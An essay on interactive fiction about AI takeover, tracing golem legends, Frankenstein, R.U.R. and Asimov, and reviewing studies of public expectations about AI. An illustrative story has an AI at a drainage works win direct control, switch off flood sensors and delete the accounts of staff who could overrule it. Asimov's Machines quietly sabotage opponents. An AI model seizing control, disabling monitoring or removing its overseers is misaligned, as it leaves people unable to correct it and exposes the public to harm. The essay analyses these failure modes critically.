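# Interactive fiction about AI takeover and control, and what it can teach about real risks

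## What interactive fiction is and what its author decides

Interactive fiction is storytelling in which events depend on choices the reader makes or text the reader enters. Each course the story can take after a choice is called a branch. A game designer, a teacher or a policy group can use the form to tell a story about AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power and people can no longer correct or remove them. The reader makes decisions and sees the consequences, but can easily forget while playing that the author arranged them.

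### The main forms

The oldest computer form is the typed-command game, also called a parser game after the part of the program that interprets the reader's typing. Will Crowther wrote the first one, *Adventure*, in 1975. Readers explored a cave by typing commands such as GO EAST, and the program described what they found. For a long time, "interactive fiction" meant almost only these games. *Interactive Fiction* (Carroll, 2025), an entry in a scholarly glossary, says that most definitions still excluded choice-based stories in the early 2010s.

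In a choice-based story, the reader picks from a menu or follows a link, as in the printed Choose Your Own Adventure books. The two forms have always overlapped. Robert Lafore's early programs invited readers to type freely, but each prompt hid a few fixed options, usually two, according to the history *Robert Lafore's Interactive Fiction* (2011).

The Interactive Fiction Technology Foundation now counts both forms as interactive fiction. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Interactive Fiction* defines the whole field as a kind of video game played mainly through text. That definition excludes games played around a table, which have much the same structure. The players say what they do, and a facilitator (the Dungeon Master in Dungeons & Dragons) decides what happens, often with dice.

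In the newest form, a language model acts as the facilitator. In *AI Dungeon*, released in 2019, the player types anything and the model writes what happens next. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern considered it the first computer game that could improvise as a human Dungeon Master does, though he found the average result in 2021 well short of that. Alex Mitchell, who studies narrative and play at the National University of Singapore, points out that the player can edit, undo or rerun any reply. Players can therefore remove outcomes they dislike, which makes it harder to learn from the consequences.

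A novel has one sequence of events, while a work of interactive fiction has many possible ones. Montfort (2003) argues in *Toward a Theory of Interactive Fiction* that such a work is a program that produces narratives, not a narrative itself. He had typed-command games in mind, but in the other forms too, the work is the whole set of possible courses of events, and a reader who plays once sees one of them.

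A scenario is a written account of how events might unfold, not a prediction that they will. Readers cannot change what happens in it, but they can dispute the claim its author makes about the world. Material moves easily between scenarios, essays and games. For example, the listed sources for the choice-based game *2050* include an essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on how AI development could end in takeover.

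The most important distinction is between interactive fiction and a simulation fitted to data. Epidemiologists modeling an outbreak adjust the infection rate until the model's output matches the recorded cases, and next month's cases can show that they were wrong. A game can look just like such a model from the outside. Sherry Turkle, who studies people and technology at MIT, met a girl who was an expert player of the city-building game *SimCity* and had drawn up her own list of its rules, including "raising taxes leads to riots". In an interview quoted in Machine Design's *Simulations cause trouble*, Turkle objected that this was a fact about the program, and that if she had written the program, raising taxes would have led to something else.

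*SimCity*'s designers, as the New Statesman observes, had to decide whether higher taxes make people work less and at what rate, just as economists do. But a designer can choose whatever answer plays well, while an economist's answer has to fit the data. Turkle sees some value in such games. According to *The Mask of the Machine* in The Wilson Quarterly, a student may learn more from *SimCity* about the trade-offs of running a city than from a textbook. But she worries, as she put it in The American Prospect, that players get used to "manipulating a system whose core assumptions they may not understand".

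### Control, misalignment, failure mode, takeover

People have control of an AI system when they can see what it is doing, correct it and stop it. A driver using cruise control has this kind of control because touching the brake switches the system off. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a research centre at Tsinghua University, distinguishes two meanings of "loss of control": the system stops behaving according to its rules or to what people want, or people lose the ability to manage it. One can happen without the other, as when a car drifts to the left but the driver can still pull over.

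A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a company scores its customer-service chatbot on how many complaints it closes. The chatbot might then start closing complaints unanswered, which would earn it an excellent score without any malfunction.

A failure mode is a specific way a system goes wrong, with a cause and a course of events. For example, a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, so the household takes out the battery, and then nobody wakes when there is a fire. "The alarm might fail" is not yet a failure mode, because it doesn't include a cause or a course of events.

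The closest everyday comparison to a takeover is a club treasurer who becomes the only signatory on the account, then the only person with the passwords, and then rewrites the rules so that the members cannot vote him out. No single step looks like a coup. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology also expects loss of control to come gradually rather than all at once. At the top of the paper's severity scale, corrective measures no longer work.

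### A night at the drainage works

The following very small story, invented for illustration, has two choices and four endings.

> It is two in the morning, and you are the only operator on duty at a city's drainage works. Heavy rain is due at four. An AI system plans the pumping, but every command it issues waits for your approval. A request appears on your screen for direct control of all equipment until eight. The stated reason is that approvals will be too slow for this storm. If you grant it, the approval window closes, and at ten past four the system issues 31 commands in one minute. The alarm panel stays dark all night. If you refuse, you approve commands one at a time and fall further behind, and water gets into the cellars of two streets.

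At six the shift ends, and the second choice is the same on both branches: read the command log before leaving, or go home.

- **Grant, read the log.** The 31 commands switched off the flood sensors. Nine streets are under water and no alarm went off. You take back control.
- **Grant, go home.** The managers hear of a quiet night and make the arrangement permanent. By spring the system has deleted the account of everyone who could overrule it, yours first.
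- **Refuse, read the log.** Among the commands you never got to are 31 that would have switched off the flood sensors. You call the engineers, and they shut the system down.
- **Refuse, go home.** Two streets have wet cellars. The next night the same request comes up on a colleague's screen.

The reader never sees that the engineers scored the system on how few alarms went off each night, but this fact underlies the endings. The scoring makes the system misaligned, and it leads to dead sensors and then to a flood that nobody notices. The ending in which the operator grants access and goes home is a takeover limited to one building.

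### The four things an author fixes

*Towards a Theory of Choice Poetics* (Mawhorter, Mateas and colleagues, 2014) breaks a single choice into its framing (whatever comes before it and affects how the reader sees it), its options and its outcomes. A whole story also has endings that a reader can reach, so the drainage story's author decided four things.

**The author decides which options exist.** In this story, the operator can grant full control or none. A real operator might hand over one pump, grant control for ten minutes and watch, or wake a colleague. The story offers none of these options, so even a careful reader may conclude that access is all or nothing. A typed-command game or a tabletop session lets the reader propose an unlisted action, but the program or the facilitator decides whether it works.

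Readers are also not very reliable judges of which options matter. In *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices*, Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues (2014) had 88 people play a story with six two-way choices. They compared the situations a player could foresee from each option on four dimensions: place, time, the character's goal and who is present. Players reported a greater sense of agency when the two options differed on at least one dimension, although the ratings also varied a good deal among choices of the same type. In the drainage story, the operator foresees the same room, night, goal and company whether the choice is to grant or refuse. The options differ on none of the four dimensions, so by this measure the most important decision in the story should feel like a minor one.

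The author decides what follows from each option by choosing a **consequence rule**, which can be fixed text, a formula, dice, a facilitator or a language model. The drainage story uses fixed text, written to fit the idea that the system, if given direct control, lowers the alarm count by removing whatever can raise an alarm, first the sensors and later the staff.

Readers see outcomes but have to guess the rule that produced them. One playthrough gives them little evidence of that rule, and may not even show whether their choices had any effect. *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, by Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, compared a branching adventure with a version in which every choice led to the same next event, after a line or two acknowledging what the player had picked. The study asked 52 players of the branching version and 54 players of the fixed one five questions about their influence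 on the story, and on four of them the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that the two versions felt the same, and the groups were modest in size and badly matched by gender (32 women in one, 7 in the other). Still, readers' feeling that they influenced the story is poor evidence that they did.

**What the player knows.** The operator does not know how the engineers scored the system. Mawhorter and colleagues call a choice blind when the framing gives the player too little information to form distinct expectations about the options. The request for access is close to blind, because the operator can guess that refusing will be slow but has no information about what the system would do with control. If the author added one sentence to the opening, saying that two sensors went dead in the last storm and nobody found out why, a careful reader would have a reason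 to hesitate, and the choice would test whether the reader noticed.

**Which endings are reachable.** The drainage story has no ending in which the operator refuses and every cellar stays dry. *Standard Patterns in Choice-Based Games* (Ashwell, 2015) catalogues the structures that an author's decisions about endings produce. In what Ashwell calls a time cave, the branches keep dividing and rarely rejoin, so there are many endings. A gauntlet has one main thread, and leaving it leads to death, backtracking or a quick return. The drainage story is a very small time cave. If it were rewritten as a gauntlet in which every refusal drowned the operator and sent the reader back to the request, the structure alone would present the handover of control as inevitable.

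### Changing one rule

Keep the storm, the request and the engineers' scoring, and alter only what the system does with direct control. Instead of removing whatever can raise an alarm, it now removes the water. Three of the endings need new wording:

- **Grant, read the log.** The 31 commands opened the storm basins. Every street is dry and no alarm went off. You take back control.
- **Grant, go home.** The managers hear of a quiet night and make the arrangement permanent. By spring nobody in the city can remember a wet cellar.
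- **Refuse, read the log.** Among the commands you never got to are 31 that would have opened the storm basins. You call the engineers, and they remove the approval step.

The rest of the text is unchanged, including the ending in which the operator refuses and goes home, but the lesson is reversed. With the sensors, the lesson is not to give up the approval step, whereas with the basins, that step is what floods the cellars. The water in those two streets, which had been an acceptable result of prudence, is now damage caused by distrust.

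Neither version is evidence about which rule a real system would follow. The two are identical up to the first choice, so a reader who refuses in both shows equally good judgement each time, and only luck makes the outcomes differ. The happy ending also depends on where the author stopped. By spring nobody has tried to take control back from the system that opens the basins, so nobody knows whether they still could.

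These stories usually cast the player as an overseer, the machine or an institution. The operator is an overseer, who has to decide from the outside how far to trust a system. In Watson's *AI Guardians*, for example, the player audits an AI agent that learned to deceive and chooses when to switch it off. A player in the machine's role would face the same storm with the goal of keeping the alarm count down and with access to the sensors. In the institutional role, common in tabletop exercises, the player is a company, regulator or government that makes rules for many such control rooms without seeing any of them. The player sees different facts in each role, and the author either writes the consequences beforehand or chooses who or what will supply them.

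## Golems, created minds and machine uprisings

Anyone who writes an interactive story about AI has to decide what the machine will do with the power the player gives it. Writers can borrow an answer from three older plots. In one, a clay servant runs amok. In another, a lonely creature turns on the man who made it. In the third, manufactured workers rise against their owners. The plots differ in what the creature wants and why nobody could stop it, so each suggests a different remedy.

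### The golem before it was dangerous

A golem is a human figure that someone shapes from earth and brings to life with holy names or letters. The word occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means an unformed body. The oldest story of such a creation is a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud. In the translation in Sefaria's *The Golem*, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that the sages made him, and tells him to return to his dust. Two other sages study the secrets of creation every Sabbath eve, produce a calf, and eat it. The creations in these stories don't endanger anyone. Peter Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, an introduction to a 2016 exhibition, reads the calf story as a joke at the expense of human fantasies of omnipotence.

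In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in Germany turned the idea into a ritual. They shaped a figure from earth that nobody had worked, then walked around it reciting combinations of letters. To undo the act, they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, describes the rite in the encyclopedia entry available online as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. He writes that none of the early sources mentions a practical use for a golem. He interprets the ritual as an ecstatic experience that marked the mystics' progress in their studies, and the figure as a symbol of that achievement.

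Moshe Idel, who added to the entry's second edition, points to similar recipes in older Arabic magic and to a wide range of Jewish views, so Scholem's reading probably doesn't fit every text. But it does fit the fact that the golems in these texts do no chores and don't go on rampages. In one legend a golem even speaks, warning its makers against idol worship and demanding its own death. The danger in that story is that people will revere the wrong thing.

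### How late the rampage is

Tales of a golem that works as a servant appeared among German Jews in the fifteenth century, according to Scholem. Tales in which the servant becomes a threat came later and concern Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm in Poland who died in 1583. *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021) traces the template of the modern story to a letter by the Christian poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674. Arnold's golem starts small and grows a little every day. It wears an amulet with the Hebrew word *emet*, truth, and its makers can stop it by removing the first letter, which leaves *met*, dead. Elijah lets his golem grow until he can no longer easily reach the amulet. When he tries to stop the golem, it falls over and crushes him.

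In Jakob Grimm's 1808 retelling, the rabbi orders the golem to pull off his boots so that it will bend down and he can reach its forehead. This works and the golem turns back into clay, but the clay falls on the rabbi and kills him.

Most people now know the golem of Prague and its maker Judah Loew, a real rabbi who died in 1609. Leviant (2008), in *Golem Revival*, notes that Loew, his contemporaries and his disciples never mentioned a golem. Scholem thought storytellers transferred the legend from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the earliest known version to a novel Seligmann Kohn published in 1834. Both dates could be right, since people may have told the story for decades before Kohn wrote it down.

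In the Prague tale, the rabbi animates the golem with a slip of paper bearing the name of God and removes the paper every Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem goes into a frenzy until the rabbi takes the paper out. According to the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, Leopold Weisel's 1847 telling remained the standard one for sixty years. Gurley reads it as a story about the limits of authority, told by a community worried about what happens when one person has too much power and does something forbidden.

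This history complicates any reading of the rampage as ancient Jewish wisdom about technology. Gelbin shows that Christian writers of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries treated golems as evidence of Jewish sorcery, and that German Romantics later used the monstrous golem as an image of a corrupt Jewish nature. But the dangerous golem was not simply a slander. Jacob Emden, a rabbi descended from Elijah of Chelm, also told the story in the early eighteenth century, though in his version the golem only slaps its maker.

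### The golem as protector

Jewish writers also told stories in which the golem defends a Jewish community against people who mean to kill its members, which makes it hard to wish the golem had never existed. Schäfer explains that it suits this task because it is big and strong, it obeys only the rabbi, it cannot talk, and no outsider can kill it.

Leviant credits this change to Yudl Rosenberg, a Warsaw rabbi who in 1909 published a book of golem stories and passed it off as an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. Leviant says the golem did only domestic tasks before Rosenberg. That seems too strong, because I. L. Peretz had already written a short story, which the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* dates to 1890, in which the golem protects the Prague ghetto and then flies into a rage. Rosenberg's book did much more to spread the idea. It drew on the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered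 Christians for ritual purposes. The Jewish Virtual Library calls the golem's connection with that charge entirely a modern literary invention.

The golem's role as protector is therefore a late addition, as the rampage was, but it changes the moral of the story. A story about a golem that gets out of hand warns people against making one. The journalist Egon Erwin Kisch, who claimed descent from Loew, was thinking of a disaster in which nobody had made one when he wrote in 1938 that "we could use a golem like that when the Nazis attack us".

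### Asking and meaning

The golems of Chelm and Prague have no desires of their own. Their makers are to blame for losing control, because they shut the golems down too late or forget to do it. An engineer would call both of these shutdown failures. Elias of Chelm could have erased the letter while his golem was still short, but he waits until it has grown too tall for him to reach. In Prague, shutdown depends on Loew remembering to do it on Fridays, and he is busy and needs somebody to remind him.

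But writers on AI usually connect magical servants with another failure, in which a machine does what people asked for instead of what they meant. AI safety researchers call this a badly specified goal. The classic statement comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Despite its title, his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) makes little use of the golem in this argument. It relies more on "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's horror story about a talisman that grants wishes. A father wishes for £200. A man from his son's factory then reports that machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy.

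Wiener concludes that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected the same of machines that learn. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory as its programmers had defined it, and could sacrifice their own side if they had left its survival out of the definition. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an earlier article, has a less apocalyptic example. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped.

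Wiener worried about whether people could correct a machine in time, as well as how they worded their wishes. People rarely state a wish perfectly, but they usually get by because they can see how things are going and change course. They can't do that when a machine acts too fast or when nobody can inspect its work until the end. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also doubted that failsafe devices would be enough, since an engineer can only design one for a danger that somebody has already recognized.

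A badly worded order is not central to any of the early golem tales. Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, comes closer. Schäfer calls the poem a direct descendant of the Prague golem legend, but this is doubtful because the poem is 37 years older than the legend's earliest known version. Gelbin reports that Jewish authors first proposed the connection in the 1840s, and she thinks later golem tales took Goethe as a model. The scenes in the legend where the golem's chores go wrong may therefore come from the poem.

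### When the servant understands

Unlike Wiener's literal-minded servant, a capable AI may understand perfectly well what its master wants. Present-day language models can explain that the father in "The Monkey's Paw" did not want money in exchange for his son's life. They would also have passed the test of Rabbi Zeira, who recognized an artificial man by his silence. A prayer book of 1560 quoted on Sefaria links speech with intelligence and says that people can make a new creature but only God can make it speak.

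Understanding an intention is different from acting on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what legislators meant by a rule and still use a gap in its wording, and if they close that gap, he will look for another. A better instruction would have stopped the apprentice's broom, but it only inconveniences the adviser. Readers can sort stories about dangerous machines by asking whether a clearer order would have prevented the harm. The system that switched off the flood sensors at the drainage works may have known all along that the engineers wanted dry streets, in which case telling it again would not have helped.

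Despite this objection, Wiener's argument still applies to training. Engineers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever earns a high score, a procedure as literal as the monkey's paw. If they score the system on alarms staying silent, the adjustments favor whatever keeps the alarms silent, regardless of what the engineers intended. The trained system may be clever enough to recognize that the score was a mistake and still have no inclination to correct it.

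Scholem noticed that his comparison between golems and computers fit less well if computers could learn. In 1965 he persuaded an Israeli research institute to name its new computer Golem Aleph, and he gave a speech explaining the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* quotes him doubting that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes and saying that the new golem seemed able to learn and improve itself. He congratulated its builders on this and asked the machine not to destroy the world. A machine that can learn to correct its mistakes may also learn things that nobody meant to teach it.

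### The mind that nobody raised

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein assembles a body, brings it to life, and runs out of the room because it looks horrible. He gives the creature no name and no instructions. The creature learns to speak by watching a family through a crack in their cottage wall, and secretly gathers firewood for them. When he introduces himself, they drive him away. He rescues a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots him. After that he starts killing people, beginning with Victor's young brother.

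The creature wants company, so he promises Victor that if Victor makes him a female companion, the two of them will live in the wilds of South America. Victor agrees, but destroys the companion when she is half-finished. He reasons that she might refuse to honor an agreement made before she existed, and that the pair might have children who would endanger humanity. In response, the creature murders Victor's best friend and then his bride.

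Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, summarize the killings as revenge for the creature's "unfortunate creation". This common summary leaves out the neglect, which the creature complains about at length, telling Victor that he was good until misery made him a fiend. He is a very eloquent murderer making excuses, so readers have to decide how far to believe him. But Shelley shows Victor running away from him, then staying silent while a court condemns an innocent servant for the first murder. Victor carries most of the blame. Some also belongs to the creature, who knows that murder is wrong, and to the strangers who attacked him because of his face.

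Patience and an education might have prevented the tragedy in *Frankenstein*. Not making the creature might have prevented it too, but Victor only considers that option with the second one.

The closest failure in AI safety is a system learning a goal that nobody intended, which can happen even when the engineers have asked for the right thing. Suppose the engineers at the drainage works had scored their system on dry streets, and in every training storm the streets stayed dry exactly when the alarms stayed silent. The system could have learned to pursue either dry streets or silent alarms, because both would have earned the same score. Nobody would find out which it had learned until a storm when it could achieve one without the other. Victor similarly never chose the creature's aims, and by the time he learns what they are, other people and events have formed them.

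The comparison doesn't extend to the remedy. Shelley's creature begins with roughly the needs of a child, which kindness would have met. A system that has learned to value silent alarms instead needs different training, and tests that distinguish that goal from the intended one before anyone relies on it. An author who gives an AI the creature's history also gives it his grievance, so readers will look for mistreatment as the cause of whatever goes wrong, though in a real system the cause may be a coincidence in the training data.

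Victor's worry about the companion fits AI much better. Even a sincere promise from one system says little about how its successor will behave.

### Workers who no longer need their owners

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor. A factory on a remote island makes the play's robots from artificial living matter, so they are not machines in the usual sense. Gelbin quotes Čapek's remark that the robot is "the Golem made flesh by mass production". Mass production makes the threat in the plot much larger than that of a single golem, which can wreck a neighborhood, because the robots do the work of the whole world.

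The factory's manager, Domin, wants to free humanity from drudgery. Customers want cheap workers, and governments discover that robots make good soldiers. People stop working and then stop having children. Helena, who came to the island to liberate the robots, persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like humans. She hopes they will understand people better and hate them less. Instead, robots with the new temperament lead a revolt. One of them, Radius, tells her he wants no master and wants to be a master himself. Domin plans to divide the robots by building factories in every country, each producing robots with their own language and color, so that they will hate one another, but the revolt comes before he can do this. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

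By the time the robots attack, humans have no workforce, no army of their own and no next generation. They lost the power to stop the robots long before that. No single character is to blame. Domin was pursuing his ideals, the shareholders wanted dividends, and each government had reason to fear its neighbors' robots. Gelbin also quotes Čapek's comment that robots must be produced because they are a war industry, and that those who think they master the industry "are themselves mastered by it". To prevent the disaster, people would have had to keep doing some of the work and soldiering themselves, which would have looked wasteful every year until the uprising.

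AI safety writers describe a failure in which machines gain power as people come to depend on their labor. A company or government hands over one task after another to them because each transfer saves money. Eventually it can't switch the systems off without also stopping food deliveries and payroll.

Such dependence can arise without revolt or resentment. Wiener suggested this when he argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot fully have both. He supposed that in ancient Rome, a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of a less intelligent owner.

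Čapek's robots are also harder to reproduce than software. Helena burns the only copy of the formula for making them, so the victorious robots cannot make more, whereas anyone with access to an AI system's files can copy it. The robots are also slaves with a claim to freedom, so an audience can reasonably take their side. Writers who reuse this plot for an AI system assume that it has a comparable claim, which is a large question that the plot doesn't settle.

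### Asimov's safeguards

Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which the creation automatically turns on its creator. As Osawa and colleagues recount, he responded with the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. In the terms of the previous section, Asimov published his consequence rule, so readers know in advance what governs a robot's behavior and can try to work out why a particular robot is behaving strangely.

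Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics rarely determine what a robot will do. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool, where it senses danger. The casual order is weak, and the manufacturer has made this expensive model unusually protective of itself. The robot therefore circles the pool at the distance where the urge to obey and the urge to retreat balance, while the men's protection against the heat runs down. One of them finally walks out into the heat so that the rule against letting a human come to harm overrides everything else. Osawa and colleagues call the Laws merely a narrative device and note that most of the stories in *I, Robot* turn on behavior that nobody could have predicted from the Laws alone.

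In the last story in that book, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Machines that obey the Laws run the world economy. Small production errors begin to damage the careers of people who oppose the Machines, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them, so they protect humanity by protecting themselves. Nobody can now correct or remove them, and Calvin is rather pleased about it. This is a full AI takeover, even though the Machines never revolt or break the Laws.

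Asimov's reply therefore undermines itself, which may be why the stories have lasted. It also skips the hardest step, because his engineers can build a law into a robot's brain and trust that it is there. Developers today can write down principles and train a system on them, but they cannot yet confirm that the system learned them.

### Remedies that do not travel

| | The golem of Chelm and Prague | *Frankenstein* | *R.U.R.* |
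|---|---|---|---|
| **What the creature wants** | Nothing | Company, then revenge | To have no master |
| **Why control fails** | The maker stops it too late, or forgets | The maker abandons it and later breaks a promise | People have handed over their work and their weapons |
| **Who is to blame** | The rabbi | Mainly Victor, partly the creature | Managers, buyers and governments together |
| **What would have prevented it** | A switch within reach and a habit of using it | Care and teaching from the start | People who could still do without robots |
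| **Nearest AI failure** | Neglected shutdown; in Wiener's magic tales, a badly specified goal | A learned goal nobody intended | Power through dependence |

A remedy for one of these disasters can lead to another. A reliable off switch would have saved Rabbi Elias, but it would have given Victor's creature one more reason to hate Victor. In *R.U.R.*, Helena treats the robots as potential fellow creatures, which is close to what would have prevented the disaster in *Frankenstein*. She gives them richer inner lives, which they use to organize. Giving a golem better understanding is no simple fix either. In some later tales, Schäfer writes, the golem becomes conscious, wants to go to school or falls in love, and obeys less willingly as it becomes more human.

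Someone who knows only one of the plots is therefore likely to apply its remedy to any problem. A reader of golem stories wants clearer instructions and a kill switch, while a reader of *Frankenstein* asks who mistreated the machine. A reader of *R.U.R.* watches for a rebellion and may overlook the jobs that people have already forgotten how to do.

### When the player is the maker

In *Choice of Robots* (2014), a choice-based novel by Kevin Gold, the player designs the robots and so bears more responsibility than the operator at the drainage works, who inherited a system designed by other people. The player starts as a graduate student building a robot and follows the consequences for about thirty years. The player's decisions raise or lower the robots' scores for autonomy, empathy, grace and military ability, which affect what can happen later.

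This changes what the player knows. The drainage operator knew nothing of the scoring and could partly blame bad luck. A player who has spent the early chapters making robots more warlike does not have that excuse when the robots fight effectively. The format can also show that a designer may make the important decision years before anybody is in danger, which a story set during a single night at a control panel cannot.

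It also allows a disaster that none of the three older plots contains, in which the robots do exactly what their maker wants and the maker is the danger to everyone else. The publisher advertises that players can conquer Alaska with a robot army. Wiener described this kind of person, the "gadget worshiper", but didn't give him a plot. He admires machines because they are efficient and never talk back, and because they let him shift responsibility for a terrible decision. That excuse is harder to use in a game where the player gives the orders.

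*The Ghost and the Golem* (Rosenbaum, 2024) returns to the golem as protector. The interactive novel is set in a nineteenth-century Jewish village in Eastern Europe under threat of a pogrom, a violent attack by a mob. In Weisel's Prague story, the golem saves the rabbi some housework, so he loses little by giving it up. But a player whose neighbors may be about to die cannot treat leaving the golem alone as the safe choice. The drainage operator faced a mild version of this problem, since refusing the system's request flooded the cellars on two streets.

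How much a player learns from either game depends partly on how much of it they see. Rosenbaum's publisher, Choice of Games, says one playthrough of one of its novels might cover around 20 percent of the words. A player who uses a golem and does well may never see where an equally sensible decision would have led.

*Choice of Robots* also lets the player open a statistics page and read the robots' autonomy and empathy as numbers. Real developers can measure what a system does in tests, but they have no dependable way to measure the goals it has learned. If they had one, the drainage system's maker would have discovered before the first storm that it had learned to aim for silent alarms.

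## How these stories affect what the public imagines and expects

Stories about AI can influence four separate things: what people can imagine, what they think is likely, how they feel about AI, and which policies they support. A person who knows *The Terminator* may find it easy to picture a war against robots, think such a war very unlikely, enjoy using ChatGPT, and still want a treaty against autonomous weapons. Arguments about science fiction often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about all four. The research so far suggests that the stories strongly affect what people can imagine and have much less effect on the other three.

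### What people can imagine

The most detailed evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures*, for which Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They held half the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024–25. None of the students was taking a science or engineering degree, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. Separately, they asked what the student expected to happen.

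The students easily came up with bad futures. They described cities in flames, people fighting robots, machine dictatorships, and humans with nothing left to do, often borrowing these scenes from films. About a third of them used a title as shorthand, including one who simply answered, "Like the Matrix!"

The students had much more trouble imagining good futures. They said healthcare and education would be better, robots would do the dishes, and lights would obey spoken commands. Very few could name a film that helped them picture such a future. Those who could named *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, though in *Elysium* only the rich people on a space station live well.

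Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. The two versions of the drainage story have it too. The bad endings contain dead sensors, nine flooded streets and a deleted account, while the happiest ending has little detail beyond the fact that nobody can remember a wet cellar. As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter suggest exercises in which a group agrees on a future it wants, then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

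The films also reach people who never watch them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. Mentioning a film shows that it came to mind easily, but doesn't prove that it shaped anyone's thinking.

It is less clear that the films cause the gap. The interviewers asked about robots as well as AI, which makes people more likely to think of films, and they did not ask about any other subject for comparison. Students might struggle just as much to describe a wonderful future for farming, because it is harder to tell a story about people who are content. One student said that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama.

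People also think of films less often when they aren't asked to imagine a catastrophe. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Only 11 percent mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the defense system that turns on humanity in those films, and 56, about 3 percent, said something about AI taking over or the world ending.

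The two results don't conflict, because a one-line survey answer gives people much less room to elaborate than a long interview. People draw on films when they need an example of a disaster, but the words "artificial intelligence" don't usually bring one to mind.

### What they think likely

Almost none of the Budapest students treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought the filmmakers had exaggerated a real worry. The students could describe something like a machine uprising better than any other future, but when they allowed that it might happen, they usually put it 100 or 200 years away. They found it easier to believe in robots that help around the house.

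Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has warned against treating fictional events as evidence about the real world. Most of these students would say they don't do this, but their denials are limited evidence, because many who denied any influence had cited science fiction anyway.

Disbelief is a problem too, because people who think machine takeover is far off have no reason to do anything about it now. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles a film. If they are right, a takeover story could make its readers less willing to listen to a similar warning from an engineer. A few students found the films so negative that they came to feel better about AI.

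In the 2021–22 interviews, students often assumed that machines would not match human creativity for a long time, if ever. By the 2024–25 interviews, that assumption had largely disappeared. The later students relied less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions. Some took the tools' fluency as a sign that the films might be right after all, while others thought that using the tools showed how exaggerated the films were. Vicsek and Pinter plausibly attribute the change to direct experience, but they interviewed different students in each round, and the later students had also lived through two years of news about AI.

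Direct claims about the world can change people's expectations a little. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

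In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, people who had read the existential headlines rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher than the control group did. On a ten-point scale the difference was 0.31 points, and it was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. A novel or game might well affect expectations less than these headlines, which readers had reason to take as reports about the real world.

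### How they feel about AI

Most scholars who write about "attitudes" have asked people what they would fund or ban, rather than how they feel. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring feelings with an experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which tested the common complaint that writers mislead the public by describing AI as if it were human.

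Researchers gave 718 Americans several pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests the next video. Each article came in two versions. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society.

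The wording made almost no difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the thirteenth.

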